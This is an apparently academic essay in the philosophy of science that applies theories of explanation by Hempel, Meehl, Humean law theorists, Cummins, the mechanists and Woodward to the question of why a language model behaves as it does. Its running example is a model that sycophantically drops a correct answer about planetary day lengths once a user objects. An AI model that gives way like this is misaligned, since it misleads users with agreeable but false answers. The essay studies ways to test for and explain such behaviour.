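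Even a rule that correctly predicts responses to new prompts may not explain them, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. Hempel gave the example of Koplik spots, small whitish spots inside the cheeks that are an early symptom of measles. He doubted that "the other symptoms always follow the spots" is a law, since a small local injection of the virus might produce the spots without the full disease. Observing ordinary patients would never reveal such an exception. Similarly, if every objection in the log contains the words "are you sure?", more prompts from the same source won't show whether the model responds to the doubt or to the wording.

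### Trait words and the dormitive virtue

In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a candidate doctor why opium makes people sleep. He answers that it contains a dormitive virtue, a power to cause sleep, and they applaud. Philosophers have since used the joke to criticise explanations that only rename what they are supposed to explain. "The model gave way because it is sycophantic" may be such an explanation.

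The candidate's answer has some content. It implies that something in the opium makes people sleep, not the fact that they take it at bedtime or expect it to work. Likewise, calling the model sycophantic implies that the cause lies in the model, which would be false if, for instance, the company running it had added a hidden instruction to agree with customers. But the answer offers very little else, and someone who applied the word "sycophantic" only after seeing a model give way could never find out that the label was wrong.

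Psychologists had a similar dispute about Edward Thorndike's law of effect, the principle that animals come to repeat a response if a satisfying state of affairs follows it. Leo Postman complained that experimenters usually find out whether something is satisfying by seeing whether the animal learns, so they cannot also cite the satisfaction as the cause of the learning. Meehl (1950) argued in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* that the law has many problems but is not circular.

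Meehl began by distinguishing two ordinary senses of "circular". A definition is circular if it relies on the word being defined, and a proof is circular if it assumes its conclusion. Defining a reinforcer as a stimulus that strengthens the responses just before it is not circular, because experimenters can measure the strength of a response without knowing anything about reinforcers. Nor was anyone assuming the law in order to prove it. But whenever an animal responds, something changes for it afterwards, even if only the feeling of its own movement. If psychologists may call any such change a reinforcer because learning followed, no experiment could count against the law.

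To remove this worry, Meehl imagined a Martian scientist who has never felt a need or a satisfaction. The Martian watches a rat run a T-shaped maze. The rat turns left and right about equally often at first, but after many runs it almost always turns right. A right turn has six consequences that a left turn lacks. The rat has twisted its body to the right, and it ends up:

- nearer a green wall
- in a wooden box with knots in the wood
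- nearer the North Pole
- nearer a dynamo on the other side of the campus
- next to a cup of sunflower seeds.

The Martian varies these one at a time and finds that only the seeds matter. It now knows that sunflower seeds strengthen right turns in this maze, a modest fact that could have been false.

The Martian then finds that the seeds also strengthen pulling chains, pressing levers and rolling marbles, and that other reinforcers strengthen just as wide a range of responses. It therefore proposes what Meehl called the Weak Law of Effect, that anything which strengthens one learnable response will strengthen all the others. An experimenter could refute this by finding a stimulus that strengthens one response but not another that the animal is known to be able to learn. Psychologists still have to discover by experiment what is reinforcing, but once they have discovered it in one setting,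 they can use it to explain learning in another.

Meehl could then interpret "he learns because he was reinforced" non-trivially, as meaning that the animal learned after a change known to strengthen responses in its species, and would not have learned without that change. He compared this to explaining a patient's symptoms by infection with the tuberculosis bacillus, which leaves out the intermediate steps but has factual content.

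### Testing whether a model is sycophantic

To apply Meehl's remedy to language models, testers would start in one setting, such as quiz questions, and find out what makes the model change its answers. The cause might be the user's disagreement, the question mark, the length of the conversation or the chance to speak again. Huang and Zhang used the Martian's method when they replayed conversations without the line of pushback. If the disagreement alone changes the answers, the testers can call the model sycophantic about quiz questions, though this is still only a label.

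To make the general word more than a label, the testers have to try it in other settings, as the Martian did with the seeds. The weak essay is an obvious choice. They can compare the model's verdict when the user claims to have written the essay with its verdict when someone else did. If the verdicts are alike, the testers have to withdraw the general word and keep the narrower description.

Meehl's law covers only responses the animal can learn, and a test for sycophancy needs a similar restriction. A model that can't distinguish weak essays from strong ones may praise them all, and its praise is then not evidence of deference. Testers first have to establish that the model's verdicts vary with essay quality when no author is mentioned.

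Testers also need to handle exceptions honestly. Meehl's Martian notices that on some days a trained rat loses its preference for the right turn. On those days the rat often ignores the seeds as well, and the best predictor is how long ago it last ate. "It wasn't hungry" is a good explanation because the Martian can check the feeding schedule before the run. If a sycophantic model holds firm about astronomy, testers likewise need a sign they can check in advance, such as a very high probability for the correct answer before the user objects, rather than just saying that its sycophancy was inactive.

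If the trait passes these tests, the trait reply to the planet exchange becomes a claim that could be false. The claim is that disagreement moves this model towards its users' views in many kinds of task, that the user disagreed, and that the model would otherwise have kept Jupiter. A pattern of activations that accompanied the behaviour in all these tasks would be a further sign of the trait, and researchers who study persona vectors look for such patterns. But the trait reply doesn't depend on finding one. Meehl explained a rat's learning at a time when, as he pointed out, nobody knew the physiology of hunger in much detail.

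### Laws that are only patterns

The metaphysical objection remains even if a regularity has excellent evidence and clear content. It arises from a view of laws that its supporters trace to David Hume. Humeans deny necessary connections between events. They think the world fundamentally consists of particular facts, which they call the mosaic, and that laws describe patterns in it without making anything happen. To distinguish laws from accidents, many Humeans use an idea from David Lewis, which *Lawful Humean explanations are not circular* (Duguid, 2021) summarises. The truths about the world can be organised into many systems, and adding facts to a system makes it more informative but also more complicated. The laws are the generalisations that serve as axioms in the system that best balances informativeness and simplicity.

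*Transitivity and Humeanism about Laws* (Jandrić and Jovanović Kozlowski, 2023) quotes two well-known critics of this view, David Armstrong and Tim Maudlin. Armstrong considered an attempt to explain why all observed Fs are Gs by the law that all Fs are Gs. If the law is only a regularity, it amounts to two claims, that all observed Fs are Gs and that all unobserved Fs are Gs. The first is what we wanted to explain, and the second has no bearing on it. Maudlin argues that Humean laws are what they are because of the mosaic, so they cannot explain why the mosaic is as it is.

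On this view, a regularity about the model would say only that it changed its answer in the planet exchange and in every other conversation of that kind. Michael Townsen Hicks and Peter van Elswyk set out the general argument in numbered steps, which Duguid reproduces. In slightly simpler words:

1. Laws are generalisations.
2. The instances of a generalisation partly explain why it is true.
3. Laws explain their instances.
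4. If A partly explains B, and B partly explains C, then A partly explains C.
5. Therefore the instances of a law partly explain themselves.

The premises have other strange consequences. Two positively charged particles repel each other today because all such particles do, and every case of repulsion helps to make that generalisation true. Particles repelling each other a century from now would then help to explain why these two repel each other today.

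Stefan Roski and Erica Shumener have tried to show that explaining an instance by a law is circular because of what the two statements say, without relying on claims about what makes laws true. Roski points out that "Socrates is a philosopher and Kant is a philosopher" does not explain why Socrates is a philosopher. Half of it repeats the fact, and the other half is irrelevant. He thinks that a generalisation can explain one of its instances no better than a very long conjunction could. Kovacs (2021), in *There Is No Distinctively Semantic Circularity Objection to Humean Laws*, replies that a conjunction can sometimes explain one of its parts. A fish may swim towards food because its school does, even though the school's swimming is just the swimming of all its members, including that fish. This example is not entirely convincing, because the fish presumably follows the other fish, and its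 own swimming then plays no part in the explanation. Kovacs argues more convincingly that the explanation is circular only if one assumes that the parts of a conjunction explain the conjunction, which is the kind of metaphysical assumption Roski and Shumener hoped to avoid.

### Two kinds of explanation and a bridge between them

Barry Loewer answered the circularity argument by distinguishing two kinds of explanation. A metaphysical explanation identifies the facts in which something consists, whereas a scientific explanation typically shows why an event happened by citing earlier events and laws. Duguid illustrates the difference with John Arbuthnot's observation that London's records showed more boys than girls born in each of 82 years from the 1620s onwards. In principle, one could explain this by listing the positions of all the particles in the city, working out which arrangements amount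 to the birth of a boy or a girl, and counting them. This would identify the facts in which the regularity consists, but it would still look like a coincidence. Ronald Fisher's explanation was that boys are more likely than girls to die before puberty, so natural selection favours having slightly more sons. According to Loewer, there is no circle because instances explain a law metaphysically, while the law explains its instances scientifically.

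Marc Lange objected that the two kinds of explanation are connected. His transitivity principle of 2013 says that if D grounds E (that is, E holds in virtue of D), and E helps to explain F scientifically, then D also helps to explain F scientifically. His example is a balloon that expands because the pressure inside it is greater than the pressure outside. That difference holds in virtue of the two pressures, so each pressure helps to explain the expansion. The pressure inside in turn holds in virtue of the forces that gas molecules exert when they hit the balloon's inner wall, so those forces help to explain the expansion too. This seems correct at each step. Lange then applied the principle to a Humean law:

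- An instance of the law partly grounds the law.
- The law helps to explain that instance scientifically.
- Therefore the instance helps to explain itself scientifically.

Since nothing can help to explain itself, Lange concluded that Humeans cannot escape by distinguishing two kinds of explanation.

Hicks and van Elswyk looked for counterexamples to the principle. A lion's position explains why there are few prey animals nearby. The position of one electron in the lion's body partly grounds the lion's position. But the electron's position doesn't explain the shortage of prey, because the lion would still have frightened them off if that electron had been somewhere else.

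Lange answered in 2018 that explanations involve contrasts. We explain why one thing happened rather than another by citing one condition rather than another. The electron's presence rather than its absence explains why this exact arrangement of particles is there rather than the same lion minus one electron. The shortage of prey depends on a different contrast, between a lion and no lion. Lange revised his principle so that explanations can be chained only if their contrasts match. In the lion example they don't, so the revised principle doesn't imply that the electron explains the shortage of prey.

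Jandrić and Jovanović Kozlowski add that the charge of circularity would still be a problem for Humeanism even if the counterexamples worked. Humeanism is a theory of all laws, so it would be enough for the transitivity principle to hold for some laws and their instances. That is true, but a critic would then need a reason to think that the principle holds for those laws. The balloon example cannot provide one, because it involves no step from a law to its instance.

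### Other ways out for the Humean

Hicks (2020), in *Breaking the explanatory circle*, denies that laws explain their instances. His example is a beer that is bitter because the brewer used a lot of hops. Hicks thinks this explanation is already complete, whereas on Hempel's model it also needs the law that heavily hopped beers are bitter. In his view, the law works like a rule of inference from the hops to the bitterness, and it explains why the hops explain the bitterness. He argues that this is plausible whatever one thinks of Humeanism, because causes and laws are very different. For example, a brewer can change the amount of hops but not the law.

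This account fits the planet exchange well. If asked why the model changed its answer, most people would say "because the user objected". On Hicks's view, the objection explains the change, and the regularity explains why an objection can explain such a change.

However, Lange had already extended the ban on self-explanation so that a fact may not even help to explain why something else explains it. Humean laws seem to break this rule, since the bitterness of this beer is one of the facts that make the law true, and the law explains why the hops explain the bitterness. Hicks replies with Lange's own point about contrasts. We want to know why the hops explain the bitterness rather than failing to explain it, and the answer is that the connection between them is lawful rather than accidental. If it were accidental, the beer would still contain hops and still be bitter. So the fact that the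 beer is bitter rather than not bitter doesn't help to explain why the hops explain its bitterness.

Jandrić and Jovanović Kozlowski argue that Hicks has chosen the wrong contrast. Humeans hold that laws depend only on facts in the mosaic, so the relevant contrast is between the bitterness of the beer and some fact outside the mosaic. This contrast completes the circle again, but it seems artificial. It distinguishes two sorts of fact that a law might depend on, whereas Hicks was asking what would have to be different for the connection to be an accident.

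Duguid keeps the claim that laws explain their instances but questions what critics mean by "explain". Lange complains that Humean laws are not responsible for the features of the mosaic. Duguid agrees, but points out that no Humean ever thought they were. He says that a Humean law explains an event by showing that the event belongs to a wider pattern. For example, New Zealand's rugby team performed a haka before its last match because it always performs one before matches.

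Explanations of this sort do not generally obey Lange's transitivity principle. A pattern that is clear at one level may be invisible among the facts that ground it, as Fisher's pattern would be in a list of particles. Duguid accepts that explanations can sometimes be chained, so that the energy of the particles in a room ten minutes ago can explain the temperature now. In his view this works because physicists have reduced the theory of heat to the behaviour of particles, but nobody has reduced all of science to the mosaic in the same way. He admits that his explanations are thinner than the ones his opponents want. A visitor who asks why the team performs a haka, for example, probably wants to hear about its history.

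Lange (2023), in *A new circularity in explanations by Humean laws of nature*, offers another version of the charge. Both explanations in it are metaphysical, so Loewer's distinction doesn't help, and the contrasts match. Lange concludes that Humeans must either accept a vicious circle or admit that what scientists do with laws isn't really explanation. A 2016 blog post, *Do laws explain regularities?*, suggests a more limited concession, in which a Humean can say that laws, together with earlier events, help to explain single events but do not explain regularities. Physics textbooks typically don't explain why opposite charges attract, and they certainly don't say that this is because it is a law.

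### What makes a network's regularities true

None of these philosophers discusses neural networks, and a trained network differs in an important way from the world as Humeans describe it. If L, the generalisation about objections, has no exceptions and is only a summary of the model's conversations, Armstrong's objection applies to it. The planet exchange is one of the conversations that make L true, so L can explain the exchange only if one of the Humean replies succeeds.

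But these conversations resemble each other because the same weights were used in all of them. For a Humean, nothing underlies the most basic regularities of physics, whereas the regularities in a network's behaviour depend on its weights, which are stored in a file that engineers can open.

Suppose engineers train two models and delete both before anyone uses them. One would have given way to objections and the other would not. If L only summarises conversations, it is true of both models, because neither had a conversation in which L could fail. For the same reason, it is also true of both that they never give way. Yet the models differ, and the difference is in their weights. An engineer who says that a model gives way to objections should therefore be understood as saying that its weights are such that it will change its answer if a user objects. This claim is true or false before the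 model's first conversation. It would be no less true if the planet exchange had never happened, so the exchange does not help to make it true. Step 2 of the argument above therefore fails, and the explanation is not circular.

Hicks discusses a similar case from Michael Strevens. All ravens are black because of the physiology that normal ravens share, together with natural conditions and the laws of biochemistry. The explanation doesn't need to cite a law that all ravens are black. A model's weights correspond to the ravens' physiology. But weights alone can't support this defence for a generalisation about many different language models, because the models don't share one set of weights in the way that ravens share a physiology inherited from common ancestors. If the models all give way to objections because their developers trained them in similar ways, the training can play the same role.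 If the models have nothing relevant in common, the generalisation is only a pattern, and Armstrong's objection applies again.

A critic might reply that weights produce outputs only because computer chips obey the laws of physics, and that if those laws are Humean, the circularity returns at that level. That is right, but features and circuits also produce their effects only because chips obey those laws. If the objection worked there, it would count equally against the mechanism reply and the regularity reply, so it can't be a reason to prefer one to the other.

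This defence against the charge of circularity works when the regularity is used to explain a single exchange, but not when it is used to explain the general tendency, because the regularity only states that tendency. The philosopher Robert Cummins thought laws in psychology were normally like this, describing effects that still need an explanation.

The defence also has a limit. The engineer avoids the circle by referring to the weights, but she has said only that something about them makes the model give way. Molière's candidate could likewise say that something in opium makes people sleep. If he had tested the drug on different patients in different circumstances, as Meehl's Martian would have done, his answer would have had content and would have explained why a particular patient dozed off. But he still could not have said what that something was. Chemists could say more in the nineteenth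 century, after they isolated morphine.

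## What a mechanism adds, and the case for explaining without one

Cummins (2000), in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, would deny that even a thoroughly tested dormitive virtue explains why a patient dozed off. He argues that laws tell us what happens but not why or how, so no law explains the events it covers. One of his examples is Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen emits:

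λ = 3645.6 × n² / (n² − 4)

Here λ is the wavelength in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) and n is a whole number greater than 2. For n = 3 the formula gives about 6,562, and hydrogen does have a red line at that wavelength. The line confirms the formula, but nobody thinks the formula explains why the line is there. Hempel's defenders accept this and have looked for a criterion to separate Balmer's formula from laws that do explain. Cummins suspects that they have failed because there is no difference to find.

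Psychologists usually call their laws effects. In the McGurk effect, people who watch a speaker's mouth tend to hear the consonant the mouth seems to be making, even if the soundtrack contains a different one. Cummins thinks it is useless to cite the McGurk effect to explain why a viewer heard that consonant, because what happened to the viewer just is the McGurk effect. Psychologists have discovered many effects, and in his view each is something to explain.

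Cummins also rejects Hempel's thesis that explanation and prediction have the same form. We understand why a falling leaf swirls, but we can't realistically predict its path. Conversely, sailors used tide tables for centuries before Newton explained the tides by the moon's gravity, and Cummins claims that the explanation did not improve the predictions at all. He exaggerates, since modern tables rely on the known periods of the moon's and sun's apparent motions. But the older tables show that people can predict something well without understanding it.

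A regularity in a network's behaviour is an effect in this sense. Cummins would call it a law in situ, a law that holds for a particular kind of system because of how it is made up and organised. The laws of motion apply to everything, so no special organisation accounts for them, and physicists can only state them. But if a model gives in to objections, something about that model is responsible, and Cummins thinks an explanation has to describe it.

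### Two machines that multiply

Cummins imagines two machines that always multiply correctly. M1 uses the method of partial products that children learn at school, and M2 uses repeated addition. To multiply 37 by 12, M1 works out 2 × 37 = 74 and 10 × 37 = 370, then adds them to get 444. M2 adds up twelve 37s. To multiply 37 by 24, M1 again needs two partial products, 148 and 740, but M2 adds up twenty-four 37s and takes about twice as long as it did for 12. M1 slows down only when the multiplier gains a digit, for instance from 99 to 100, while M2 needs just one more addition for that step.

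The two machines give the same products but differ in how long they take. Cummins calls multiplication a capacity of both machines, and M2's timing an incidental effect of the way M2 multiplies. He thinks psychologists mainly want to explain capacities, and that incidental effects are useful because they help decide between rival accounts of a capacity.

Even the timing isn't conclusive. A third machine, M3, might multiply by some other method, calculate how long repeated addition would have taken, and wait that long before answering. Investigators might expose M3 by disabling its timer but not its multiplication, or by giving it numbers so large that it can't work out the delay in time.

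Speed is little evidence of a language model's method, because the model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token however hard the question is. Its mistakes may be better evidence, since a model that adds column by column should make most of its errors where it has to carry a digit, whereas one that has memorised common sums should fail on unusual pairs of numbers.

A useful assistant must be able to correct itself when a user points out a mistake, and the sycophantic tendency to give way to objections could itself be a by-product of this ability. If a model corrects itself by lowering its confidence in whatever the user disputes, it will also abandon some correct answers.

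### Functional analysis

According to Cummins, we explain a capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities and showing how they combine, which he calls functional analysis. An assembly line can produce a car because each worker does a relatively simple task and the tasks are organised. The simpler capacities needn't belong to separate parts, however. A cook's capacity to bake a cake breaks down into capacities such as cracking eggs and stirring, which all belong to the whole cook.

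One possible analysis of the planet exchange is that the model recognises the user's remark as disagreement, lowers the score of the disputed answer, picks the best remaining answer and words an apology. Cummins finds an analysis more interesting if the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the original and different in kind, so that their organisation has to account for the difference. By this standard, the analysis is only modestly interesting, because recognising disagreement requires a good grasp of language, and most of the difficulty remains in that step.

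An analysis may also describe a method that the system doesn't use. Partial products are a valid way to multiply, for example, but M2 doesn't use them. Cummins therefore requires an analysis to end in capacities that researchers can explain by examining the system itself. In 2000 he noted that this would be a problem for neural networks, because you can train a network to do a task that you have no idea how to do, and afterwards you may still have little idea how the network does it.

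### Parts and their organisation

Philosophers known as mechanists hold that explaining a system's behaviour means describing the mechanism that produces it, including how its parts affect one another. They accept both constitutive and etiological explanations. Siegel and Craver, in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, illustrate the two with the kidney, which regulates the concentration of dissolved substances in the blood. A constitutive explanation describes how the kidney's filters and tubules work together to do this. An etiological explanation gives earlier causes, such as how the kidney develops in an embryo or how natural selection shaped it.

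*The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (Kaplan and Craver, 2011) proposes a test for constitutive explanations, the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement (3M). The variables in the model must correspond to parts, activities or other features of the mechanism, and the mathematical relations between them must correspond to causal relations in the mechanism. A model that fails this test redescribes the phenomenon without explaining it.

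The test is easy to apply to M2. Suppose someone times M2 and finds that multiplying by k takes t = ck seconds. If c is only the number that best fits the measurements, the formula describes M2's timing without explaining it. If the investigator then opens M2 and finds an adder that takes c seconds per addition and runs k times, each term in the formula corresponds to something in the machine, and the same formula helps explain why M2 takes twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12.

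Mechanists and their critics disagree about how much detail 3M demands. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, reads Kaplan and Craver as also claiming that a model explains more as it includes more relevant detail. Siegel and Craver reply that 3M doesn't imply this, and doesn't require a model to include every detail. They say it only separates models that reveal something about the mechanism from models that reveal nothing. That requirement is easy to meet, and a claim that a network's disagreement feature promotes agreement could meet it without specifying any weights.

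### How researchers apply these ideas to networks

Millière and Buckner think that serious research on what language models can do has to look for mechanisms. They warn against the Re-description Fallacy, their term for arguing that a model lacks some ability because it only predicts the next token or multiplies matrices. Such descriptions are true of the model whether or not it has the ability. They also argue that mechanistic explanations offer opportunities for control that explanations by regularities do not. This seems too strong. If a model changes its answer whenever users write "are you sure?", the company that runs it can control its behaviour by rewording or deleting the phrase. Knowing the mechanism would give the company further ways to intervene, including some that work when it can't change what users write.

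In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that people need mechanisms to anticipate what a network will do in new situations, since nobody can test every possible input. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label saying "phone" on it. According to Kästner and Crook, ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this. A method that highlights the important parts of an image would have pointed to the label but not explained why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. Researchers then found units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Someone who knew about those units could have predicted the mistake without testing a labelled apple.

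Kästner and Crook recommend a method from the life sciences. Researchers decompose a behaviour into sub-functions, locate each one in a part of the network, and check the result by putting the pieces back together. One team did this by setting the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand and comparing its responses with the original's. Kästner and Crook admit that the method is slow and expensive, and may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high.

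Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Roughly, such explanations concern the network itself, describe things that are really in it, trace causes, and could turn out to be wrong. They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness to a network. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful, over some range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the network's activations at that layer. An account of M2 as a machine that uses partial products would be behaviourally faithful for the final products, but its intermediate values would be wrong, because M2 never computes 370 in one step when it multiplies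 37 by 12.

By this definition, an exact copy of the network would be a perfectly faithful explanation, so people who want to understand the network must want more than faithfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that good explanations are compressions that help people understand. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long record of where a pendulum was at each moment. This requirement is sensible, but it doesn't favour mechanisms. The pendulum's equation is a law of the kind Hempel had in mind, and "the model gives way to objections" also compresses a long record.

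### A horse and a very large table

Grzankowski (2024) argues in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour. He criticises a Microsoft team that gave the language model GPT-4 tasks based on research into human intelligence and concluded that it showed sparks of general intelligence. When a child passes such a test, we can reasonably infer that the child reached the answer much as an adult would, because we already know that children's brains work much like adults'. Researchers have no such background knowledge about GPT-4.

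One of Grzankowski's examples is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Investigators questioned Hans with and without blinkers, in front of a crowd and alone, and with questioners who did or didn't know the answers. Hans succeeded when the questioner knew the answer, and he turned out to be responding to people's unintentional cues. The case supports the claim that the process behind a behaviour matters. But as Grzankowski acknowledges, the investigators discovered the process by observing more behaviour, without examining the horse's brain.

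Testers who know only a behavioural regularity can't tell whether a single process produces it. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a given length and replies by looking up the next line. There are far too many conversations for such a machine to exist in practice, but suppose that it and an ordinary language model both change correct answers when users object. In each case, deleting the objection would have preserved the answer. The language model may have a single process that handles all objections, whereas the machine has a separate entry for each conversation and nothing inside it connects them.

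### Explaining by intervention

The main alternative is James Woodward's interventionism. In *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, Woodward (2007) divides recent theories of causation into causal process theories, which are about the process that connects a cause to its effect, and difference-making theories, which start from the idea that a cause must make a difference to its effect, compared with some suitable alternative. Interventionism is a difference-making theory. In the version that Millière and Buckner give, X directly causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while all other variables stay fixed.

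An intervention on X must affect Y only through X, if at all. Deleting the user's objection from the planet exchange, for example, also shortens the conversation. If the model then keeps Jupiter as its answer, the shorter conversation might be the reason. A better experiment replaces the objection with a neutral remark of about the same length.

On Woodward's account, a generalisation explains if it is invariant, meaning that it still holds under at least some interventions on the variables it mentions. It doesn't have to be a law, and it can mention a particular object, fail in extreme conditions, or concern only probabilities. "This model changes 80% of its correct answers when users object" could therefore explain why the model changed an answer, although the same figure posed a serious problem for Hempel's account. The generalisation is explanatory because people can use it to answer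 questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

This requirement also deals with the standard counterexamples to Hempel's model. Lengthening a flagpole's shadow with a lamp would not make the pole taller. Salt dissolves whether or not anyone casts a spell on it. Siegel and Craver remark that a storm would still come if someone had pulverised all the barometers. An experiment can likewise test whether the language model's apology is a cause of its new answer or only a symptom. Testers can insert a reply without an apology, let the model continue, and see whether it still ends up answering Saturn.

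Some of Cummins's cases also look different from this point of view. In studies of the McGurk effect, researchers change the mouth movements in a video without changing the soundtrack, and viewers hear a different consonant. The mouth movements therefore explain why a viewer heard one consonant and not another. Cummins is right that the name of the effect explains nothing, but anyone who knows about the effect knows which cause to cite. Balmer's formula still doesn't explain the spectral lines, because n only numbers them and nobody can change a line's number to see whether the line moves. Tide tables don't explain the tides either, because low tide doesn't cause high tide.

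Testers can also refine generalisations about behaviour to answer more questions. The rule about objections does not explain why the model chose Saturn, but Saturn has the second-shortest day of the planets, so the model may be switching to the runner-up. Testers could ask for the highest mountain above sea level, object when the model says Everest, and see whether it switches to K2. If it usually chooses the runner-up, they can explain why it said Saturn rather than Mars, without knowing anything about its internals.

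### The hot nail and the balloon

Hammering a nail makes it hot, whatever the temperature of the hammer. Cummins says the prevailing theory in the seventeenth century treated heat as a substance that spreads from hotter things to cooler ones, and couldn't account for this. People could measure the effect and predict how hot a nail would get, but Cummins says they had no idea why it happened until scientists understood heat as vibration.

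By Woodward's standard, people who knew that hammering heats nails, but not why it does, could still know why a particular nail was hot. Someone had hammered it, and it would have stayed cool otherwise. Cummins conflates the question of why a particular nail is hot with the question of why hammering heats nails, and his claim that laws never explain is plausible only for the second.

Siegel and Craver make the same distinction with the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure, volume, quantity and temperature. Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer and it pops. The gas law helps to explain why, although it doesn't mention molecules. At constant pressure, warming the gas from 20 to 50 degrees Celsius increases its volume by about 10%, and with less heat the balloon might have survived. But to explain why gases expand when heated, we have to explain the law itself, and that explanation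 has to be about molecules. Woodward and other critics had accused mechanists of denying that the gas law can explain anything. Siegel and Craver reply that mechanists like themselves accept Woodward's account of causes and want to add an account of what goes on inside a mechanism.

In the planet exchange, then, the user's objection and a well-tested regularity can explain why the model changed its answer, but not why it generally tends to give way. Mechanists and interventionists nearly agree on the general question, and both reject the view that citing a regularity never explains anything.

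The general question can also be answered without a mechanism. Grzankowski borrows an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which a metal strip in a thermostat changes shape as the air cools, completes a circuit and turns on a boiler. One explanation of why cool air turns on the boiler is that an engineer put the strip there to act as a switch. A training signal that rewards agreeable answers could similarly explain why a language model tends to give them, and an experimenter could test this by training two copies of the model with different rewards. Siegel and Craver would classify this as an etiological explanation of the tendency, but it would not show which part of the network to alter.

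### Equations without parts

Some cognitive scientists explain behaviour with equations for how a whole system changes over time. A well-known example is the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model, which Kaplan and Craver discuss. If people move their two index fingers back and forth slowly, they can keep them either in step or alternating. As they speed up, the alternating pattern breaks down and the fingers fall into step. The model describes this with one variable, φ, for how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle:

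dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Moving in step (φ = 0) is stable whenever a and b are positive. Alternating (φ = 180°) is stable only if b/a is greater than 1/4. The model assumes that b/a falls as the movement speeds up, so at some speed the alternating pattern becomes unstable. None of these symbols stands for a muscle or a neuron.

Some defenders of dynamical models accept that these models explain by covering law. One can deduce from the equation and the speed of the movement that the fingers will fall into step, much as Hempel required. They add that such models not only fit old data but also make quantitative predictions for conditions nobody has tried. Mechanists reply that a model can predict successfully without explaining, as tide tables do.

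This reply is weaker for finger movements than for the tides. An experimenter can speed up a metronome and make the fingers start moving in step, so the equation does describe what happens under an intervention, at least for speed. It explains why the pattern changed when it did. But Kaplan and Craver can fairly say that the equation alone doesn't explain why people's fingers follow it.

Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, argues that computational explanation in neuroscience is distinct from mechanistic explanation, so 3M is the wrong test for it. Something similar could be true of networks. If many models with quite different internals back down when users object, a detailed mechanism for one of them will not explain why they all do this, though their shared training or the task itself might. Kästner and Crook are more hopeful that mechanisms will carry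 over from one model to another, because networks that do a complex task efficiently may tend to arrive at similar solutions.

### What behaviour contributes to the study of internals

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers can't interpret a network's internals without studying its behaviour in varied circumstances. They adapt an argument they credit to Krakauer and colleagues (2017), that neuroscientists need to study behaviour to understand the brain. They criticise a common way of looking for beliefs in language models, in which researchers train a probe to separate true statements from false ones using only the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, researchers treat what it detects as a candidate for the model's beliefs. But most true statements are also widely believed by experts, so the probe may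 be detecting what experts believe instead.

Friedman and Duede worry even more about the difference between belief and what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for a trial without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one situation to another, but what people accept depends on what they are doing and what is at stake. A probe that works on a list of statements can't distinguish the two.

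In the planet exchange, the model may represent Saturn as the planet with the shortest day after it switches its answer, or it may just be going along with the user. Later in the same conversation, testers could ask it to rank the planets by length of day for a school textbook, or tell it that a mistake would be expensive. If it goes back to Jupiter, that is evidence that it was only going along with the user. Without such tests, it is hard to know what to call a pattern of activations that persists after the switch.

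This is a good argument against relying on probes alone, but probes are the weakest of the internal methods. Friedman and Duede go further about desires, suggesting that even perfect access to a model's internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient to find out whether it has any. That may be right if having a desire is largely a matter of what a system tends to do in different situations. It is less convincing about how a model produces its answers, because two models could go back to Jupiter in all the same circumstances for different internal reasons.

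Williams and colleagues call the contrast between mechanistic and behavioural approaches "at best, misleading". In their view, a good behavioural study measures how often a model succeeds, but also maps unexpected behaviour in unusual cases, finds patterns in how the model breaks down, and looks for signs of particular algorithms. Timing Cummins's multiplying machines is this kind of work. The timings don't reveal an adder, but they rule out partial products unless something like M3's timer is involved, and they suggest what to look for when someone opens the machine.

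### Regularities about parts

The mechanistic account of the planet exchange cites a feature that responds to the user's disagreement. But "this feature becomes active when the user disagrees" is itself a regularity about part of the network. Researchers would establish it by recording activations on many inputs, much as testers record answers. If regularities don't explain behaviour, it is hard to see how a mechanism made up of them could. Explaining the feature in terms of smaller parts would introduce regularities about those parts too.

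Williams and colleagues describe mechanisms nested inside other mechanisms. One neuroscientist may treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity, while another explains it by describing the channels that let ions through the neuron's membrane. Both levels are real, and which matters more depends largely on what the researchers want to do. Formal work on causal abstraction tries to make precise how such levels relate. Kästner and Crook add that researchers don't have to describe individual weights, since a fairly abstract description is often enough.

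Cummins requires analysis to continue until researchers can explain the remaining capacities by examining the system. He points out that what needs explaining is partly relative. An engineer can analyse a circuit into logic gates and then describe the gates in terms of transistors, without having to explain transistors. In fundamental physics, explanation stops because we can only say how things are.

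The search for deeper mechanisms ends much sooner in a neural network. Below the features and circuits are the weights and some simple arithmetic, which anyone with the file can inspect. Explaining how a network multiplies two numbers requires no further mechanism, unless the question is about the hardware. But an explanation at this lowest level is the full computation, which people can't follow. Useful explanations therefore have to come from a level between the behaviour and the weights, where they rest on regularities that researchers haven't derived from the weights.

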